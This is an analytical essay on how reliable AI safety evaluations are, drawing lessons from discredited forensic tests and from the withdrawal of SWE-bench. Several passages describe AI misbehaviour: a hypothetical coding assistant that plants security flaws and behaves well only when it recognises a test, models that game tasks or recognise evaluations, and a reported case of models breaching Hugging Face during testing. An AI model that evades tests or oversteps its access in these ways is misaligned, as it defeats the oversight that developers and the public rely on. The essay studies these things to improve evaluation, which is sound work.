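The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the test has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one (*L* = 100*C*). Each of the last two rows changes one assumption.

| Policy | Loss from dangerous models released | Loss from safe models held back | Total |
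|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 2.00*C* | 0 | 2.00*C* |
| Always hold back | 0 | 0.98*C* | 0.98*C* |
| Release only if the model passes | 0.80*C* | 0.10*C* | 0.90*C* |
| Same, but *L* triples because a pass leads people to drop other safeguards | 2.40*C* | 0.10*C* | 2.50*C* |
| Same, but *s* falls to 0.2 because models recognise the test | 1.60*C* | 0.10*C* | 1.70*C* |

Under the original assumptions, using a test that misses four in ten dangerous models is the best policy. It is much better than releasing models untested, and would still be better at any sensitivity above about 0.05. But it is only slightly better than holding back every model. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 0.9%, and under these assumptions releasing it makes sense only if that chance is below 0.99%. If the test's sensitivity were below 0.56, or the initial chance of danger were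 above 2.2%, holding back every model would be better. So whether a flawed test is worth using can depend on what the developer would do without it.

In this example, gaining one percentage point of sensitivity prevents about twice as much loss as adding one point to the false positive rate causes. A stricter threshold is therefore worthwhile as a safety margin if it adds fewer than about two points to the false positive rate for every point of sensitivity it gains.

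The National Research Council advised against using calculations like this to make policy on polygraph screening, because it thought the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak and reasonable people disagreed about how to weigh things like staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers rough models generally better than none, but advises caution when a conclusion is sensitive to the details. A reasonable compromise is to use the formula to find the inputs that matter most, without treating its output as conclusive.

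In the example, one of those inputs is sensitivity, which is hard to measure without models known to be dangerous. As a partial solution, Kaur suggests running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and reporting how often the test detects it. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. That rate would still be too high for a model that deliberately hides its ability.

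### False assurance

A test can do harm if people trust a pass too much. In the example, if a pass leads people to drop other safeguards and *L* triples, the expected loss rises to 2.5*C*, which is more than the expected loss from releasing the model untested with the safeguards in place.

The National Research Council found this kind of overconfidence among people who worked with the polygraph. After talking to officials at several agencies, it concluded that many considered anyone who passed "cleared". The council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed even if tested three times during his 15 years of spying. It therefore welcomed proposals by the Hamre Commission, a panel on security at the nuclear weapons laboratories, to make spying harder to do and easier to detect by other means. Such measures lower *L* whether or not the test works.

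AI developers deliberately relax some safeguards when a model passes its safety tests, because safeguards are costly and a harmless model doesn't need them all. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare do this in different ways. Under the framework of G42, an Emirati company, a model at the lowest risk level needs only basic safeguards and may be eligible for open-source release. After such a release, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Naver, a South Korean company, plans to keep monitoring even low-risk models after release, which gives it a chance to limit the damage if the rating was wrong.

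How far a developer can safely relax safeguards depends on how much a pass lowers the risk. In the example, a pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 2.2. If dropping safeguards multiplies the harm from a dangerous model by more than that, the public is at greater risk from a model that passed than from an untested one with full safeguards.

Safeguards can also weaken after a release that was justified at the time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an argument against relying on capability tests alone. A test is evidence about one version of a model, but developers keep updating their models. A good result also doesn't show that the developer will maintain its oversight or resist commercial pressure to weaken its controls.

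### What happens if the model recognises the test

Recognising a test can help a dangerous model pass, which lowers the test's sensitivity. In the example, a drop in sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the expected loss to 1.7*C*. That is still better than releasing the model untested, but much worse than holding it back, which has an expected loss of 0.98*C*. The extra loss arises because the developer doesn't know that the test has got worse. A developer who knew could work out that a passing model still had a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and hold it back.

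In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to study models that plan around a test. They imagine an AI coding assistant whose goal is to put security flaws into people's software. The developer gives it 1,000 test tasks and releases it to do 10,000 real tasks only if it inserts no flaws during the test.

Tests can limit the damage even when they fail to catch the assistant. Suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real work and gains nothing by behaving well after release. Its best strategy would be to insert a flaw in about one task in 1,000. The tests would then catch it about 63% of the time, and if it got through, it would insert only about ten flaws in its 10,000 real tasks.

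If the assistant can tell tests from real use, it behaves perfectly in every test and inserts flaws freely after release, so passing is no evidence that it is safe. More tests may not help even if the assistant is usually unsure whether it is being tested. If it expects an unmistakable sign of real use eventually, it can behave well until it sees one.

Kovařík and colleagues describe these models as basic illustrations and warn against applying them too literally. They also respond to the objection that testing creates a false sense of safety because it will eventually fail for superintelligent systems. They accept that this might happen but consider the evidence far from conclusive.

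### Can an invalid test still be useful?

Polygraph examiners also defend their test as a way to deter misconduct and obtain confessions. The National Research Council accepted that a test people believe in could be useful in these ways, but said this usefulness was separate from the test's validity. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they think is real.

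This defence has been influential. The Webster Commission, which reviewed the FBI's security programmes, recommended more polygraph screening without taking a position on whether the test can detect lies. The council thought screening probably deters some people, but found strikingly little scientific evidence about what produces or prevents the effect.

It also saw problems with relying on deterrence. Evidence that a test is invalid will eventually undermine people's belief in it. Until then, that belief can also mislead the officials who use the results, since they may have to take the test themselves and hear the same claims about it. Fear of the test also affects honest employees. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which effectively suspended those officers, sometimes for years. Deterrence can be a reason to keep a test, but it doesn't justify trusting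 people because they passed.

AI tests might deter misbehaviour too. In the game-theoretic example, the coding assistant inserts few flaws because any task might be a test. This deterrent effect requires tests that look like real tasks but, unlike the polygraph's, doesn't depend on a false belief about the test's accuracy. Independent tests may also put pressure on developers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025, said the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe, but that they were critical for encouraging developers to do their best on safety. This effect is plausible, but about as hard to measure as deterrence by polygraph.

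The clearest side benefit of AI tests is finding faults that developers can fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives two examples. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users online, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses while testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the protections substantially stronger by the end.

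These faults were real whether or not anyone believed in the tests, so this benefit is more solid than the polygraph's. A test with low sensitivity can therefore be worth running even if a pass is only weak evidence of safety. But developers often test a model, fix the faults they find and test it again. If they repeat the same test, a pass may show only that they fixed those particular faults, so they need new tests to find out whether the model is safer in general.

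A flawed test can also help testers decide where to look more closely. UK AISI described a system in which quick automated tests take a few days, worrying results lead to one or two weeks of more thorough work, and the most serious cases get several weeks of expert testing. A false alarm then leads only to extra testing, which is usually much less of a loss than withholding a safe model, so testers can set a low threshold for further testing. However, a model that passes the quick tests may never be tested more thoroughly. The institute considered it an open question how far the quick tests could replace the thorough ones.

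### Best available evidence or false comfort?

Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, but that it is hard to know at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from a test beyond its specific setting. But Mallen thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game their tasks, they are not pursuing a very long-term goal.

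The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam is more worried. In an open statement quoted by NPR, he wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal testing. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on their own during safety testing. Holding back a dangerous model therefore carries some risk, which the formula leaves out. If a dangerous model that was held back still did a tenth of the harm it would do after release, the expected loss in the example would be 1.18*C* for always holding back and 1.02*C* for testing. Earlier tests and better containment would improve both policies.

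The most direct attack on the whole approach is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. The adviser argues that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their work won't cause a catastrophe. The adviser also says that people take evaluators' silence about extinction as reassurance, and that testing draws money and attention away from regulation. The adviser has a stake in this last point, since the essay suggests that funders of evaluations should fund ControlAI instead.

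Several readers replied that testing helps regulation because lawmakers can more easily require tests if competent testers already exist. One reader compared this to US drug regulation, which developed in stages before the government required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were safe and effective. Neither side offers much evidence of how testing has affected the amount of regulation.

Part of the disagreement is about *L*. If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, testing is better than holding back every model only if the test's sensitivity is above about 96%. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would set *L* far higher, and no current test could then justify a release unless *p* were extremely small. People also disagree about what would realistically happen without the test.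 A government would probably have to enforce a rule that holds back every model until its developer proves it safe. Without such a rule, developers may release models with no test at all, and a flawed test can improve on that much more easily.

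## How have unreliable tests been withdrawn or repaired?

American institutions withdrew or repaired, at least partly, three flawed tests that had been used for years to make serious decisions about people. The FBI stopped using bullet-lead analysis in 2005, and it added DNA testing to microscopic hair comparison. Kidney doctors began removing a race adjustment from a routine estimate of kidney function in 2021.

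### Bullet-lead analysis

The FBI first tried this method after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963, and later used it when police had no gun or when a bullet was too damaged to show marks from the barrel. Chemists measured traces of elements such as arsenic and copper in the crime-scene bullet and in the suspect's ammunition. If the amounts were close enough, they declared a match, on the theory that each batch of lead had its own composition. Some examiners went further. At the 1988 trial of a murder defendant whom the state later executed, one told the jury that he could determine whether bullets came from the same box, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's Crime Scene Bullet Analysis Test Flawed*.

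The FBI had evidence against such claims by 1991, but examiners kept testifying. *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes* (Solomon, 2007) describes an internal study that found identical bullets in boxes packed 15 months apart, and several compositions within a single box. In 1996 the FBI began measuring seven elements instead of three, which should have made false matches rarer, but the FBI also doubled the margin of error for declaring a match.

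The challenge that ended the method began when Jacqueline Behn, whose brother Michael was facing a murder charge in New Jersey, asked an FBI metallurgist, William Tobin, for help. The FBI didn't allow its employees to give such help, so Tobin looked into the method after he retired in 1998. He and another metallurgist found that the composition of a batch changes during manufacture, and that shops in one community often sell many bullets with the same composition. Tobin began testifying for defendants. *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005) suggests that Behn's campaign may have done as much to end the method as the scientific review that the FBI later cited.

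The FBI asked for that review in 2002. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found the chemical measurements sound but the statistics poor. One procedure grouped bullets by comparing each with the next. If bullet A resembled B and B resembled C, all three could end up in one group even if A and C were clearly different.

Even a correct match could be weak evidence. The council estimated that one uniform volume of lead could produce between 12,000 and 35 million small-calibre bullets, while manufacturers made about 9 billion bullets of all kinds a year. If bullets were spread evenly across the country, the chance that an unrelated bullet came from the same volume would be between one in 750,000 and one in 257. Bullets aren't spread evenly, so the chance could be much higher in a town that had received a large shipment, and nobody had the sales data to calculate it.

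The council recommended better statistics rather than an end to the testing, and would have let examiners testify that a match made a common source of lead more likely. The laboratory spent over a year putting the recommendations into practice and had largely repaired the test when its director, Dwight Adams, decided that such general testimony had no value to a jury. The FBI (2007) says it stopped the testing mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could establish what a match signified. LeBeau (2013), in *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies*, adds that the press had labelled the method "junk science".

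### Did it help that only the FBI used the test?

By the early 1980s only the FBI Laboratory was doing bullet-lead analysis, so its director could end it for the whole country. No one person can end bite-mark comparison that way, because any American judge may admit it. The FBI also had little to lose by stopping. Wright and LeBeau (2005) explain in *The FBI Laboratory's Response to Recommendations Regarding Comparative Bullet Lead Analysis* that the equipment was expensive and that other laboratories had never taken up the method.

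Having one main user made the test easy to drop once its owner had doubts, but it had also made the test harder for anyone else to question. No rival laboratory was there to get different results, and Wright and LeBeau note that judges admitted the evidence every time it was challenged under the Daubert and Frye rules.

The FBI was much slower to deal with the people it had helped convict. It had analysed bullets in about 2,500 cases, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than one in five. In 2005 it wrote to about 300 agencies asking them to inform prosecutors, but it said publicly that it still supported the method's scientific foundation. Internally, the laboratory had reanalysed 436 cases with one of the council's statistical methods and found that at least seven results would change. According to Solomon, it knew that other methods would change many more.

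In late 2007, after an investigation by *The Washington Post* and the television programme *60 Minutes*, the FBI agreed to review its examiners' testimony. LeBeau reports that the FBI judged 150 of 232 transcripts (65%) inappropriate. It counted testimony as inappropriate if the examiner linked a bullet to one box, overstated a match in some other way, or failed to mention that many unrelated bullets would also match.

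The results for defendants varied. A Maryland court ordered a new trial for Gemar Clemons. New Jersey overturned Michael Behn's conviction, but prosecutors convicted him again with other evidence. In North Carolina, prosecutors conceded that the bullet evidence against Lee Wayne Hunt lacked scientific support, and a lawyer for his dead co-defendant said the co-defendant had acted alone. As of November 2007, the courts had refused Hunt a new trial.

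### Hair comparison and the DNA check

An examiner uses a microscope to compare a hair from the crime scene with a sample of the suspect's hair, often about 50 hairs, on more than 20 features. Hairs vary even on one head, and different people's hairs can look alike. Nobody knew how many people would match a given hair. Cole, Paredes and colleagues (2023) note in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that a leading researcher was warning by 1976 that an examiner could say only that a suspect might be the source, but FBI examiners continued to claim or imply more.

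DNA testing gave the FBI an independent way to check its hair matches, and some turned out to be false. *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a release by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports that 74 of the 329 wrongful convictions overturned through DNA testing involved faulty hair evidence. Three of the people cleared had been convicted partly on testimony from FBI examiners. In 2012, the FBI agreed to review old cases with the association and the Innocence Project.

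By March 2015 the reviewers had read testimony from 268 trials in which an examiner had helped link the defendant to the crime. They found erroneous statements in 257 (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and nine of those had been executed. By 2018 the reviewers had found erroneous statements in 450 of 484 transcripts (93%).

An "error" in this review was a statement that went beyond the science, which isn't the same as a wrong match. The reviewers counted three kinds:

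- The examiner said or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or described a match as rare, without valid statistics.
- The examiner cited the number of hairs he had compared in his career as evidence that the match was right.

An examiner could say any of these things about a hair that really was the defendant's, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the FBI matched the wrong person. The DNA recheck, which found nine false matches in 26, comes closer to measuring that, but the sample is small.

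The reviewers also checked 1,729 written laboratory reports and found errors in only about half. Cole and colleagues think errors were more common in testimony most likely because examiners wanted to help win the case once they were in court. They acknowledge that testimony is longer than a report, which leaves more room for mistakes, and that the two sets of cases may differ.

Careful wording didn't protect defendants either. Cole and colleagues studied 125 people who were convicted partly on hair comparison and later exonerated. State and local examiners had stayed within the FBI's limits in 61% of their cases, typically by saying that a hair was "consistent with" the defendant's. That can be true of many people's hair, but jurors may not realise it. This problem would have remained if the FBI had only corrected its examiners' language.

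The FBI instead combined the microscope with mitochondrial DNA tests, which became routine in its hair cases around 2000. It couldn't repair the method everywhere, because it had trained several hundred state and local examiners. It urged the states to audit their own cases, but Cole and colleagues knew of only 17 that had begun, and none had published results by December 2023. The FBI hasn't published its transcripts, case names or full coding rules, so outsiders can't check the 96% figure.

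### The race adjustment in kidney estimates

Doctors judge how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. They use an equation to convert that level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For years the standard equations raised the result for Black patients, because Black participants in the original studies had more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. One widely used equation, from 2009, multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159.

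The adjustment affected who could get a transplant. American patients who aren't on dialysis start to build up waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. The adjustment raised a result of 18 to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so a patient with that result had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. It tends to slightly underestimate function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others, but unlike the old equation, it doesn't delay Black patients' access to the transplant waiting list because of their race.

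The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, then corrected past decisions. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, every kidney programme had to search its list for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-neutral calculation and apply for the missing time on their behalf. OPTN (2024) reported that all 230 active programmes had confirmed by January 4, 2024 that they had done so. By the time of the report, 2,709 candidates with corrected waiting times had received a kidney from a deceased donor.

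Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's effects in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HealthDay reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years, between January 2023 and June 2025. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings (95% interval 3.5 to 7.0), according to ConsultantLive. The estimate relies on a change in the trend when the policy began, so other changes around that time could explain part of the increase.

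The correction came too late for people who had died waiting, and it did not help those whose doctors had never referred them. Because kidneys are scarce, moving some candidates up the list also moved others down. But the correction reached thousands of people within a year, mainly because one organisation controlled the rules and hospitals could put their old blood results into a better equation. The FBI could likewise recheck its old bullet matches, but doing so could not by itself correct a jury's verdict.

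### Reopening old convictions

Prisoners who want to challenge a conviction with new science often run out of time. Solomon reported in 2007 that they typically had two to four years, and that this time was running out for most people affected by bullet-lead evidence. In the hair cases, the Justice Department promised not to raise such deadlines against federal prisoners, and the FBI offered free DNA tests if a court or prosecutor asked for them. But most of the testimony had been in state courts, where the promise about deadlines didn't apply.

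In 2013, Texas passed a general law, Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure, that lets prisoners return to court with scientific evidence that wasn't available at trial or that contradicts the science the prosecution used. The prisoner has to show that the jury would probably not have convicted if it had heard this evidence. In 2018, the state's highest criminal court relied partly on this law to overturn Steven Mark Chaney's conviction, which was based on bite-mark evidence.

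The law covers any discredited method, so lawmakers don't have to act again each time one fails. But the prisoner still has to discover that the science has changed, find the old records and meet the burden of proof. The transplant network gave the work to hospitals instead, which is probably why its correction reached so many more people.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, is a recent example of an AI test that was publicly withdrawn. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after experts removed faulty problems from an older version. It became a standard measure of coding ability, an ability OpenAI tracks under its safety framework.

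OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark in February. The first was faulty scoring. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some hidden tests, for example, rejected working code because it didn't use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

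The other reason was contamination. Models had seen the problems or answers in training, so a higher score could reflect better recall rather than better programming. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce solutions or details of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions.

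OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Models had scored up to 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. They could do this because some hidden tests were too lenient, and a model may also guess or remember a requirement that the instructions leave out.

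These withdrawals were quick compared with the forensic cases. OpenAI had the answers, could inspect every task and had little to lose, because a flawed coding score doesn't by itself decide whether a model is released. But other organizations didn't have to follow its decision. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it.

OpenAI published an audit of a test that the whole industry used and advised others to stop reporting it. It is less clear whether any developer has withdrawn a safety test in this way. Anthropic came close when it stopped using its AI research suites for its decision and announced that it planned to drop its test of DNA design, but these were its own tests and it was changing its own practice. A developer that withdraws a safety test should also identify which models it released because of that test. If it has kept the models'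 answers, it can rescore them, much as hospitals recalculated old blood results.

### Would the proposed remedies have helped?

One proposal is to give each test expiry conditions, which set out in advance what evidence would end its use. A developer might promise to retire a test if an audit finds faults in more than a tenth of its tasks, or if models start to recognise it much more often. Such a rule could have stopped the FBI's claims about boxes of bullets in 1991, when its own study contradicted them. But someone has to look for the evidence and obey the rule. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers check for contamination and track whether a test is still valid, which would supply some of that evidence. Ideally, an outsider should decide whether the condition has been met, because a company can otherwise rewrite its own rule.

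In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a reproducibility requirement for papers at the NeurIPS conference. Each paper would list every safety claim it makes, the claim's scope and the materials needed to check it. Authors would publish those materials or, if the materials were dangerous, show them to confidential reviewers. Authors who could do neither could still describe the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

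The list of claims is the more useful part of the proposal. Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the main fault in bullet-lead analysis, because another laboratory would have measured the same chemistry and found the same matches. But an examiner who had to write down "this bullet came from this box" and list the evidence for it would have had none to list. The rule would cover only conference papers, however, and developers mostly justify releases in system cards and risk reports.

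Researchers can also check how accurately testers judge models whose faults are already known. They can use Kaur's reference model with a known dangerous ability, or train models with hidden faults and count how many an evaluation finds. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright et al., 2023) draws the same principle from PCAST's report and other reviews of forensic science. If testers found the fault in all 20 of 20 models, researchers could be 95% confident that the test catches at least 86% of models with similar faults (0.05^(1/20) = 0.86). They would also need models without faults to measure false alarms.

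The trials work best if nobody knows which cases are trials. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips fake evidence into its examiners' ordinary work, and its director says real evidence is often in such poor condition that it is hard to imitate. AI testers have to keep evaluators from learning which models are faulty, and keep the models from detecting that they are being tested. Even then, a fault that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

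For common misbehaviour, developers can use a test to forecast how a model will behave and then check the forecast after release, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Like the use of DNA to check hair comparison, this compares the test's answer with one that doesn't depend on the test. It is probably the strongest remedy where it is possible, but it can't do much for tests of weapons or catastrophic sabotage, because real cases are too rare.

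The last proposal is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators. The bullet-lead review suggests that who chooses them matters more than who pays. The FBI commissioned that review but, according to an FBI statement, had no say in selecting the 13 panel members and attended only their public sessions. Even so, the panel criticised the FBI's statistics and testimony. AI developers usually decide which evaluators get access and for how long, and the voluntary AEF-1 standard can't make them offer better terms. A regulator or an industry fund could assign evaluators instead, but somebody would still have to act on the findings. The FBI acted on the bullet-lead review, while most courts kept admitting bite-mark evidence after PCAST rejected it.

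### Four guidelines, applied to a virology test

These remedies are more useful if testers know which part of a test's justification is missing. *Scientific guidelines for evaluating the validity of forensic feature-comparison methods* (Scurich, Faigman and Albright, 2023) offers a way to find out. It proposes asking whether a forensic method has a plausible theory behind it, whether the research on it is well designed, whether other people can repeat the findings, and whether there is a valid way to reason from group results to an individual case. These guidelines are inspired by the ones Austin Bradford Hill wrote for judging cause and effect in epidemiology, and they aren't intended as a checklist with a pass mark.

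One claim to check in AI testing is that a score above 0.80 on Anthropic's long virology exercises means the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these exercises.

The theory is plausible but incomplete. An attacker needs a workable plan, and a model that can't produce one probably won't help much with planning. But the attacker also has to carry out the plan by hand, and the exercise doesn't test that step.

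The research design is the weaker point, because the exercise measures a model working alone while the claim is about a person using it. Mythos Preview also scored above 0.80 on both exercises, yet biologists who wrote laboratory plans with its help fell well short of the mark Anthropic had set for them. That small trial doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that people using a model that scores high on the exercise can still get modest results.

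Outsiders can't simply rerun an exercise that Anthropic has good reason not to publish. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme, confidential reviewers could run it several times with the same model and have different graders score the answers. This would show whether the score of 0.81 is reliably above 0.80.

Applying general results to this particular model is the hardest step, because it requires the exercise's sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose, for illustration, that these were 90% and 60%. A score above the mark would then multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). A score below it would cut those odds to a quarter (0.1 / 0.4), so the exercise would give stronger evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous.

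Nobody has those figures, and getting them would require laboratory trials with several models of different ability. Until then, a score of 0.81 is a good reason to keep strong filters and test further, which is roughly how Anthropic used it, but it is poor evidence that the model differs in an important way from one scoring 0.79.
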